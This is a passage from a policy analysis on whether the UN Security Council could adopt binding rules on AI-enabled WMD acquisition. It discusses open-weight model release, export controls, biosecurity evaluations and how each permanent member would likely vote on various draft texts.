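This is the best evidence so far that a developer could publish weights and keep some protection, but the models were small. DeepSeek V4 Pro has about 230 times as many parameters, and a larger model might infer some of what the filter removed. Filtering also does not stop a model from using dangerous information it gets from elsewhere, and it cannot change weights that are already public.

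OpenAI tried to measure the remaining danger directly before it published its gpt-oss models in August 2025. Its researchers trained a version to be as harmful as they could make it, assuming that someone else would do the same. That version still performed worse than o3, which OpenAI had judged to be below its threshold for high biological risk. It also added little biological capability beyond that of open models other companies had already published. The second comparison is less reassuring than the first, because if every developer measures its model against the last release, the general level of danger can rise without any single release appearing to cause the increase.

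### The American stake

The Trump administration argued in its AI Action Plan that open models could become global standards in business and research and therefore had geostrategic value. It let developers decide whether to publish their models and promised a supportive environment for those who did. The Biden administration had been more cautious in tone, but in 2024 its Commerce Department also advised against restricting open weights and recommended monitoring them instead.

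American companies disagree about open-weight models. Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's technology chief, told Axios that the leading US laboratories were "clearly worried" about open-weight competitors and were lobbying Washington against them (Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026)). Krikorian is not neutral, since Mozilla has long campaigned for open software, but companies that charge for access do have an interest in limiting free alternatives. A Council rule against publishing powerful weights would hit Chinese developers hardest and help OpenAI and Anthropic. But it would also stop American companies from releasing powerful open models, even though the Action Plan encourages open releases and the administration seems to want American open models to replace Chinese ones.

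Chip controls are the other part of American strategy. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) credits these controls with helping keep OpenAI and Anthropic ahead, though Chinese rivals are finding ways around them. The controls have also become a bargaining tool. In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to China in return for a quarter of the revenue.

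A duty like those in Resolution 1540 would work much better for chips than for model weights. Chips are physical objects, few companies can make the best ones, and customs officers can count them. But a duty on chips would face China's objection to the American restrictions. It would also come too late to stop anyone from running a published model. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the best models from a year or less earlier.

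### China's open models and its draft export controls

China has gained more than any other country from open release. Just Security's *Open Questions for China's Open-Source AI Regulation* reports that Zhou Hongyi, head of the software company 360 Group, credited DeepSeek's strategy with helping to turn China from a follower in AI into a leader. TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* describes open development as a way for Beijing to extend its influence abroad. In September 2026, the Chinese diplomat Fu Cong urged governments at the Security Council to promote open-source models, ABC News reported.

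Three weeks later, on 16 October, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. According to Stan (2026), in *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*, they would ban the export of models trained on China's "core data" and of agents built mainly for defence, critical infrastructure or core government work. A large model would need an export licence if it met any one of three conditions:

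- Its developer used at least 10²⁶ calculations to train it.
- It has at least two trillion parameters.
- It ranks among the ten most capable in the world.

Chinese officials have written the kind of definition that the drafters of a Council resolution lack. Its first condition is the same as in Biden's abandoned rule and ten times the EU's threshold. Diplomats will also recognise the officials' reasoning from Resolution 1540, because a commerce ministry spokesperson told reporters that "non-state actors" could obtain some of these technologies and endanger national security and humanity's common security. But the spokesperson's example was AI that writes and alters malicious software, and the ministry's answers to reporters did not mention WMD.

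The exemptions matter as much as the controls. Technology that is already public would fall outside the rules, and companies that wanted to publish a model for the first time would get a nearly automatic licence. According to *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* in the Chinese magazine 南风窗 (2026), the open versions of Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max would be exempt, although both models have more than two trillion parameters, while Baidu's ERNIE 5.0, which is about as large, would not be because it is closed. Stan quotes a social media account linked to the state broadcaster as saying that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and received permission for open release and overseas licensing by 22 October.

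Xinhua's *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (2026) confirms that offering a restricted model through a website or app would not count as an export, so foreigners, including terrorists, could also keep using it. The draft mainly concerns who acquires Chinese technology. 南风窗 connects it to Manus, a Chinese start-up that moved to Singapore and agreed to sell itself to Meta before Beijing blocked the deal in April 2026.

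The controls could still have a side effect under Resolution 1540, because it covers relevant technology on a state's national control list. If China adopted its draft, someone could argue that the resolution covers a restricted model with dangerous biological capabilities and requires China to secure it. China would probably reply that it listed the model for other reasons. The argument would not apply to open versions, because they would not be on the list.

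China might tighten these exemptions one day. AsiaOne notes that in July officials talked with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about restricting foreign access to the most advanced models. According to TechRepublic, companies reportedly warned regulators that tighter controls would slow the spread of their products. But a government willing to restrict its models for its own reasons may still refuse to let the Council decide when it must do so.

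### France, Russia and Britain

France's leading AI company, Mistral, made its name by publishing a free model in September 2023, five months after it was founded. In December 2025 it published Mistral Large 3, its most capable model at the time. Publishing its models helps Mistral sell to governments and companies that want to run AI on their own computers without depending on an American supplier. The French armed forces are among its customers.

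The EU's AI Act exempts open-source developers from some of its paperwork, but not if their models pose systemic risks. The European Commission can also order a developer to recall a model, though this would do little about copies that people had already downloaded. France could therefore accept tests before publication more easily than a rule that the most capable models must stay closed.

Russia has an interest in other countries continuing to publish model weights. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their services in Russia, and Russian developers have relied on Chinese weights. T-Bank, a large online bank, built its models on Alibaba's Qwen, and the technology company Yandex started from Qwen's weights for one of its own models in 2025. Russia does not depend wholly on foreign models, since the state-controlled bank Sber trains its own GigaChat models and has published some of them. But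 limits on releasing weights would leave Russian companies with fewer good models to build on, and Moscow could fairly argue that the limits widened the American and Chinese lead.

Britain has less to lose, because no British company has built its strategy on open weights as Mistral has. Google DeepMind publishes the smaller Gemma models, but its American parent company decides whether to release them.

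### The argument over open release

Clément Delangue gave the Council a practical argument for open models in September 2026. "We were attacked by AI, but more importantly, we defended ourselves with AI", he said of the break-in at Hugging Face, where his staff had turned to a less restricted Chinese model, as Reuters reported. Defenders often have to ask a model the same questions as attackers, and a company under attack cannot wait for a supplier to decide whether to trust it.

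His example is better evidence against clumsy restrictions than for open weights. Hugging Face also makes its money from hosting open models. An American developer could have helped by giving vetted defenders a less restricted version of its closed model. But vetting takes time and favours well-known organisations, and a small hospital in Liberia might never get through it. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) also mentions that users can adapt open-weight models to their needs and collaborate more easily.

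Biosecurity researchers, who study how to prevent deliberate and accidental outbreaks, answer that defence is slower in their field. A company can repair its software within days of discovering an attack, but developing and distributing a vaccine takes months at best, and by then a contagious pathogen may have spread around the world. Wide access to the same model may therefore help attackers more than defenders in biology, even if the opposite is true in cybersecurity.

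The best-known case against releasing model weights is a 2023 paper by Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues, *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access to pandemic agents?* Volunteers played attackers seeking a pandemic virus, using Meta's open Llama 2 model and a copy with its safeguards removed. The original usually refused to help, but the altered copy gave some participants nearly all the key information they needed to obtain the virus. The paper concluded that releasing the weights of future models would be dangerous, however well their developers had trained them to refuse.

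Their experiment had no group that used only the internet, so it could not show how much the model added. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) raised this problem and argued that critics of open models should measure how much risk the models add beyond existing tools. It found too little research to do so for most kinds of misuse. Later trials included an internet-only group, with the mixed results described earlier, but mostly tested closed models.

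Biosecurity researchers and advocates of openness disagree partly about who should carry the burden of proof. Because publication is irreversible, the researchers would rather delay a harmless model than release a dangerous one. Advocates of openness reply that delay also harms people, such as scientists who cannot afford the closed models, and that a rule based on possible future harm would have no clear limit. A government can find either view convincing, but governments with successful open-weight companies have a reason to prefer the second.

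### Which duties would collide with these policies

A duty to keep the most capable models closed would conflict with the declared policy of the United States and China, and would threaten Mistral's business and Russia's supply of models. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes a compromise in which riskier models would be released less openly. Most releases would be unaffected, but somebody would have to decide which models were too dangerous, and that decision could be worth billions to a competitor. If each government decided for its own companies, it would be tempted to be lenient.

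A duty to test models before publication would cause less trouble than a limit on release. French developers already have to assess the riskiest models, and filtering dangerous text out of training data looks cheap. But if the government had to stop the release of any model that failed, the duty to test would become a limit on release. If it didn't have to, governments would have a warning, but the weights could still spread.

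A criminal ban on using AI to acquire WMD would barely affect industrial policy, because it applies to the person who misuses a model, open or closed, and places no burden on careful developers. It would be harder to enforce against users of open weights, since someone who runs a model at home leaves no record with the developer. The police would have to rely on informants, purchases and other ordinary evidence, as they do with a suspect who learned from books.

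The Trump administration already favours screening orders for synthetic DNA. Screening would help even against an open-weight model, which nobody can recall once it is released. Companies that make DNA would bear the cost, and many of them already screen voluntarily. Screening would not address chemical or nuclear weapons, or biological agents that people can obtain without ordering DNA.

Incident reporting would also be compatible with open release. Unlike OpenAI or Anthropic, which can see suspicious requests in their own records, Moonshot cannot see what people do with downloaded copies of Kimi K3, so governments would depend on cloud companies, DNA suppliers, laboratories and the police to notice and report misuse. A developer might dislike the publicity, but it could still publish the weights of its next model.

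## Which versions of a resolution could avoid a veto

The duties that would burden AI companies least are also the most likely to pass. But a permanent member votes on a whole draft, and its vote depends on how much it dislikes the draft and how much a veto would harm it. A simple model treats these two factors separately.

### A model of the vote

Let *g* be what a permanent member gains from the draft compared with having no resolution. It covers everything the government cares about, including security, burdens on its companies, the precedent the draft would set and any accusation it implies. It is negative if the government would prefer no resolution. Let *c* be the political harm to the member from vetoing, such as embarrassment and damaged relations with the sponsors.

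Suppose the draft will pass unless this member vetoes it. If the member lets it through, it ends up with *g*. If it vetoes, there is no resolution but it has paid the cost, so it ends up with −*c*. Its vote then follows:

- If *g* is above zero, it votes yes.
- If *g* is between −*c* and zero, it abstains.
- If *g* is below −*c*, it vetoes.

The draft passes whether the member votes yes or abstains, so the model assumes that governments abstain to record their displeasure.

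In early 2004, the word "interdict" in the draft resolution made *g* negative for China. Nobody knows whether *g* was below −*c*, because the sponsors never put that draft to a vote. China might only have abstained, since a lone veto of a text on terrorist weapons would have been politically damaging so soon after the September 2001 attacks. But the sponsors could not be sure of that and wanted a unanimous vote, so they deleted the word, and China voted yes.

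In 2024 the sponsors of the space resolution recruited 65 co-sponsors, which made a veto more politically damaging. Russia vetoed the draft anyway, probably because a yes vote or an abstention could have looked like a concession to the American accusation. Its *c* may also have been low, because it had already vetoed several drafts since invading Ukraine. The sponsors could have raised Russia's *g* by adding a ban on all weapons in space, but that would have made *g* negative for Britain, France and the United States.

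If another member is certain to veto, a second veto would have a downside without affecting the outcome, so even a government with *g* below −*c* would abstain. China's abstentions on drafts that Russia vetoed are therefore weak evidence that China could have tolerated them.

A popular clause does not stop a permanent member from vetoing a draft it dislikes for other reasons. The North Korea sanctions draft that China and Russia vetoed in May 2022 called on states to stop North Koreans from using their territory for malicious cyber activity. Security Council Report says the language on cyber activity apparently had strong support during the negotiations.

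The model cannot predict a vote by itself, because outsiders have to guess *g* and *c* from what governments say and do. It is more useful for comparing changes a sponsor could make. The numbers below illustrate how the American vote might shift and are not estimates.

| Draft and circumstances | Security benefit | Fear of precedent | Burden on companies | *g* | *c* | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
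| Ban on terrorists using AI to seek WMD | +3 | −2 | 0 | +1 | 3 | Yes |
| The same ban plus compulsory model testing | +4 | −2 | −7 | −5 | 3 | Veto |
| Ban plus testing, after Congress has required testing | +4 | −2 | −1 | +1 | 3 | Yes |
| Ban plus testing, after public anger makes a veto costlier | +4 | −2 | −7 | −5 | 6 | Abstain |

A change in American law would make the administration want the stricter text, while public anger would only make the administration unwilling to veto it. In either case, the Council could adopt the text if at least nine members voted for it and no other permanent member vetoed it.

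### How the five would probably vote

None of the five governments has said how it would vote on any of the six texts below, so the votes in the table are inferences from positions that mostly concern AI in general. The last text combines the criminal ban with an independent body that could investigate how states and companies comply.

| Text | United States | China | Russia | Britain | France |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
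| Presidential statement | Agrees | Agrees | Agrees | Agrees | Agrees |
| AI wording in a resolution after the 2027 review | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Duty to criminalise non-state actors' use of AI to seek WMD | Yes or abstains | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Duty to require safeguards from developers | Vetoes | Yes or abstains | Abstains | Yes | Yes |
| Limits on releasing or exporting weights | Vetoes | Vetoes | Abstains or vetoes | Abstains | Abstains |
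| Criminal ban plus an independent monitoring body | Vetoes | Abstains or vetoes | Vetoes | Yes | Yes |
| **Stated position** | Rejects global governance of AI; encourages open models; treats biological misuse as a security problem | Wants all countries to stop non-state actors misusing AI; opposes barriers to technology; wants transparency to be voluntary | Wants national controls and consensus; doubts that AI in general belongs in the Council | Wants common global standards and independent checks on developers | Wants common rules and a global mechanism within the UN; favours open AI |

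### Texts that do not bind

The Council has come close to adopting the weakest of these texts. Xinhua's *UN Security Council voices concern over evolving nature of terrorist attacks* (2026) describes the counter-terrorism text of 11 September as a presidential statement, which supports the UN news service's account of its form. In the statement, the Council stressed that states need to cooperate against terrorists' use of new technologies. Xinhua's summary mentions drones and the internet but not AI, which the Indian news agency's report quoted as an example. A sponsor would still need to name AI clearly and add WMD.

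Even wording this general can fail. According to a UN transcript, a speaker at a UN conference in mid-2026 said governments reviewing the General Assembly's counter-terrorism strategy could not agree on language about new technologies. The speaker expected them to renew the strategy without substantive changes.

Council members seem more willing to express concern than to request action. Early drafts of the Council's October 2024 statement on science apparently encouraged the Secretary-General to cover scientific advances in his reports, and mentioned expert advice and partnerships with scientists. According to Security Council Report, members removed these passages, along with a reference to anticipating the effects of science. A presidential statement on AI and WMD would probably meet the same resistance if it requested regular reports.

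AI wording in a resolution after the 2027 review would carry more weight, though it need not impose a duty on states. In Resolution 2325, which followed the 2016 review, the Council called on states to take account of rapid advances in science and technology when they carry out Resolution 1540. Naming AI in a similar sentence would be a small change. The greater risk is that members would disagree about the rest of the resolution, as they did in 2022 over the experts' role and women's participation. Members will also be under less pressure to settle such disputes, because the committee's mandate runs until 2032 and the Council could finish the review without adopting anything.

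### A binding criminal ban

A sponsor could write that all states "shall" make it a crime for a non-state actor to use AI to develop, acquire, make or use WMD, and for anyone to knowingly supply or alter an AI system for that purpose. The Council has ordered states to pass criminal laws since Resolution 1540. In 2014, it unanimously adopted Resolution 2178, which requires states to prosecute people who travel abroad to join terrorist groups.

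China has given some reason to expect its support. According to Security Council Report, China urged the Council in the September 2025 debate to give due priority to the misuse of AI by terrorists, extremists and transnational criminals. Russia could present the ban as an extension of Resolution 1540, which it co-sponsored.

The ban would place little burden on the five permanent members, but it would also bring them little benefit, because existing law already covers most of the conduct. In the model, *g* is therefore positive but small, and one unwelcome phrase in the resolution could make it negative.

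American officials are particularly sensitive to such phrases. In 2025 the United States voted against a General Assembly resolution on military AI because it risked "creating a global governance regime", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. The resolution only convened informal exchanges in Geneva. The vote suggests that a sponsor should write about terrorists and weapons, and leave out any institution that might look like the start of AI governance. It does not show that Washington would veto something equally mild in the Council, because no state can veto an Assembly resolution and a no vote there has much smaller consequences.

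### Duties on developers and limits on weights

The United States would probably veto a resolution that clearly required governments to make developers test their models or build in safeguards. Xinhua reports that when Guterres asked the Council in November to make AI companies accountable, he compared them with the makers of aircraft, medicines and nuclear technology. Governments license much of what those industries do, so his comparison suggests the kind of regulation that the Trump administration opposes.

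Vaguer wording might turn the American veto into an abstention. Resolution 1540 requires "appropriate effective" measures but lets each state decide what these are. A new text could require similar measures to keep AI systems from helping non-state actors acquire WMD. The United States could then argue that its voluntary testing programme was enough, while France relied on European law and China on its own security assessments. All five permanent members could accept this wording because each would read it differently. But a government could then claim to comply without requiring developers to change anything.

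If China, Russia and the United States all abstained on such a text, Britain and France would need the votes of seven elected members to adopt it. Some governments object to the Council writing rules at all. Security Council Report records that in a 2024 debate on cyber threats, Egypt warned against using the Council as "a legislative body", and Switzerland said developing rules of behaviour was the General Assembly's prerogative. Other governments could make the same objections to rules for AI developers.

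Limits on releasing model weights would be more likely to draw a veto, because they would conflict with both American and Chinese policy. A sponsor could instead ask each state to apply its own export controls to dangerous models. China's draft controls would fit such a clause, but they exempt published models, which terrorists can most easily run without supervision. China might still object if the clause seemed to endorse American controls on chips.

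### Adding a monitoring body

A permanent member that supports the criminal ban could still veto a resolution that includes a monitoring body, depending largely on the body's powers. The existing 1540 Committee could ask states what they had done about AI, and all five permanent members could accept this because the committee needs every member's approval to act. An independent panel that investigated laboratories or companies would worry Russia, China and the United States for different reasons.

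Cost could also be an obstacle. In its *Explanation of vote* in the General Assembly's 2025 disarmament committee, the United States recognised the significance of the UN's new Global Mechanism on information security but insisted that it must not add "exorbitant costs" to the UN budget. The United States had joined the consensus on the relevant resolution, so it does not oppose every UN body that deals with technology. It might accept a few extra staff for the 1540 Committee more readily than a new office.

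Council members can already discuss the subject in an informal expert group on technology, which first met in November 2026. Security Council Report had recommended such a group in March 2026, and interested members could start it without a resolution or full consensus. Britain had launched a similar group on protecting civilians in 2009. The technology group can help members understand a threat, but it does not negotiate texts and cannot require states to report to it.

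A sponsor who still wanted an independent panel could put it in a separate draft. If a permanent member vetoed the panel, the ban could still pass. Britain and France would then have to decide whether they wanted the ban without the panel.

### Why states' own arsenals would have to be exempt

All six texts assume that the Council would leave the permanent members' own weapons alone. On 1 December 2025 the General Assembly voted on a resolution about AI in nuclear command, control and communications, the systems governments use to detect attacks, make decisions and send orders to their nuclear forces. The Arms Control Association calls the resolution the Assembly's first attempt to address the risks of AI in these systems. It demanded that states maintain "human control and oversight" over the systems until they eliminate nuclear weapons.

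The UN General Assembly adopted the resolution by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to its *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025). The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* lists Britain, France, Russia and the United States among the nine opponents, but not China. *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus*, from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, reports that every nuclear weapons state either opposed the resolution or abstained, so China must have abstained.

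None of the five supported the resolution, although several had accepted something close to its main demand. In 2022 Britain, France and the United States committed to keeping people in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, and in November 2024 Biden and Xi affirmed the same principle. But the Assembly's demand covered whole systems, not only the decision to launch. A government might want AI to analyse warning data or route messages while leaving that decision to people. It might also accept human control as its own policy but not want other states to set the terms.

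These votes do not prove that the four opponents would have vetoed the same words in the Security Council. In the Assembly, they could vote no without defeating the resolution and being blamed for it. But a binding Council text would affect them more, because it would place a legal duty on them concerning their most secret weapons. Several might also veto it together and share the blame.

An exemption would therefore have to cover state arsenals and the people who lawfully work on them. Resolution 1540 does this through its definition of a non-state actor, which a new text could reuse. But that would leave the same uncertainty that surrounded A.Q. Khan in 2004. If a scientist with official connections used AI to help make a weapon, investigators would first have to establish whether the government had authorised the work.

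Many states would resent an exemption that favoured the nuclear powers. Sponsors could refer to disarmament in the preamble, a concession that worked in 2004. They might add a sentence on human control of nuclear weapons, but the five governments' votes in 2025 suggest even this would take careful negotiation.

### Published proposals for a Council mandate

Morocco has made the proposal closest to the criminal ban. In the September 2025 debate, it suggested that the Council consider an approach similar to Resolution 1540 for AI capabilities in the hands of non-state actors and terrorist groups. Security Council Report attributes the idea only to Morocco. Morocco's wording covers more than WMD and could include drones, cyberattacks or propaganda. A text that broad would raise many of the definitional problems that a ban limited to WMD could avoid.

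In *Reassessing Non-Proliferation in the Age of Autonomous Systems*, Nicolini makes a legal case that Resolution 1540 is inadequate because it does not account for intangible AI technologies with both civilian and military uses. The argument is more persuasive about AI models than about terrorists' conduct, which the resolution already covers. It therefore supports a duty on developers better than a new criminal ban, but such a duty is much harder to pass.

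Security Council Report, a policy research organization, says that relations among Council members may make it difficult to adopt a formal text on AI or cyber threats. The Center on International Cooperation sees no consensus for a new agenda item or body. It recommends using existing tools instead, such as holding regular briefings on AI, paying closer attention to AI in the Council's work on particular countries, and clarifying when AI-related events threaten the peace under Article 39.

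These forecasts are less discouraging for a narrow ban than they seem. The Council already has an agenda item and a committee on WMD non-proliferation, so a ban would not need new ones. The Council has also put a sentence about AI into a resolution on another subject, Resolution 2840, though that sentence was probably not binding.

### Whether a text weak enough to pass would matter

Critics could reasonably say that the permanent members would accept a criminal ban because it would change so little. One more offence is unlikely to deter people who plan mass murder. Developers could go on releasing the same models, and governments could present the resolution as proof that they had dealt with the problem.

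Supporters could reply that Resolution 1540 also repeated laws the permanent members already had, and that it mattered more in countries without them. A new resolution could help those countries prosecute people who knowingly supply or alter AI models for terrorists, even if no weapon results. It would also give the 1540 Committee clear grounds to ask every state about AI and to match governments that need help with those that offer it.

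A resolution could do more without regulating AI models by also requiring DNA suppliers to screen orders and customers, as the Trump administration favours. Britain issued voluntary guidance on screening in 2024. China and Russia would still have to agree, and they might ask who would decide which DNA sequences were dangerous.

Supporters also argue that the Council often starts with modest texts and builds on them. Its work on small arms, such as rifles and pistols, gives this some support. The Council held its first debate on small arms as a separate subject in 1999 and adopted presidential statements on them over the next eight years. It passed its first general resolution on them in 2013, according to Security Council Report. Meanwhile, it used arms embargoes and peacekeeping missions to deal with small arms in particular conflicts.

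Fourteen years is a long wait when open-weight models trail the best closed ones by less than a year. Presenting the ban as a first step could also give the United States more reason to oppose it, because American diplomats fear that a harmless text would lead to stricter ones. A sponsor who needs the American vote would have to defend the ban on its own effects, which are useful but modest.
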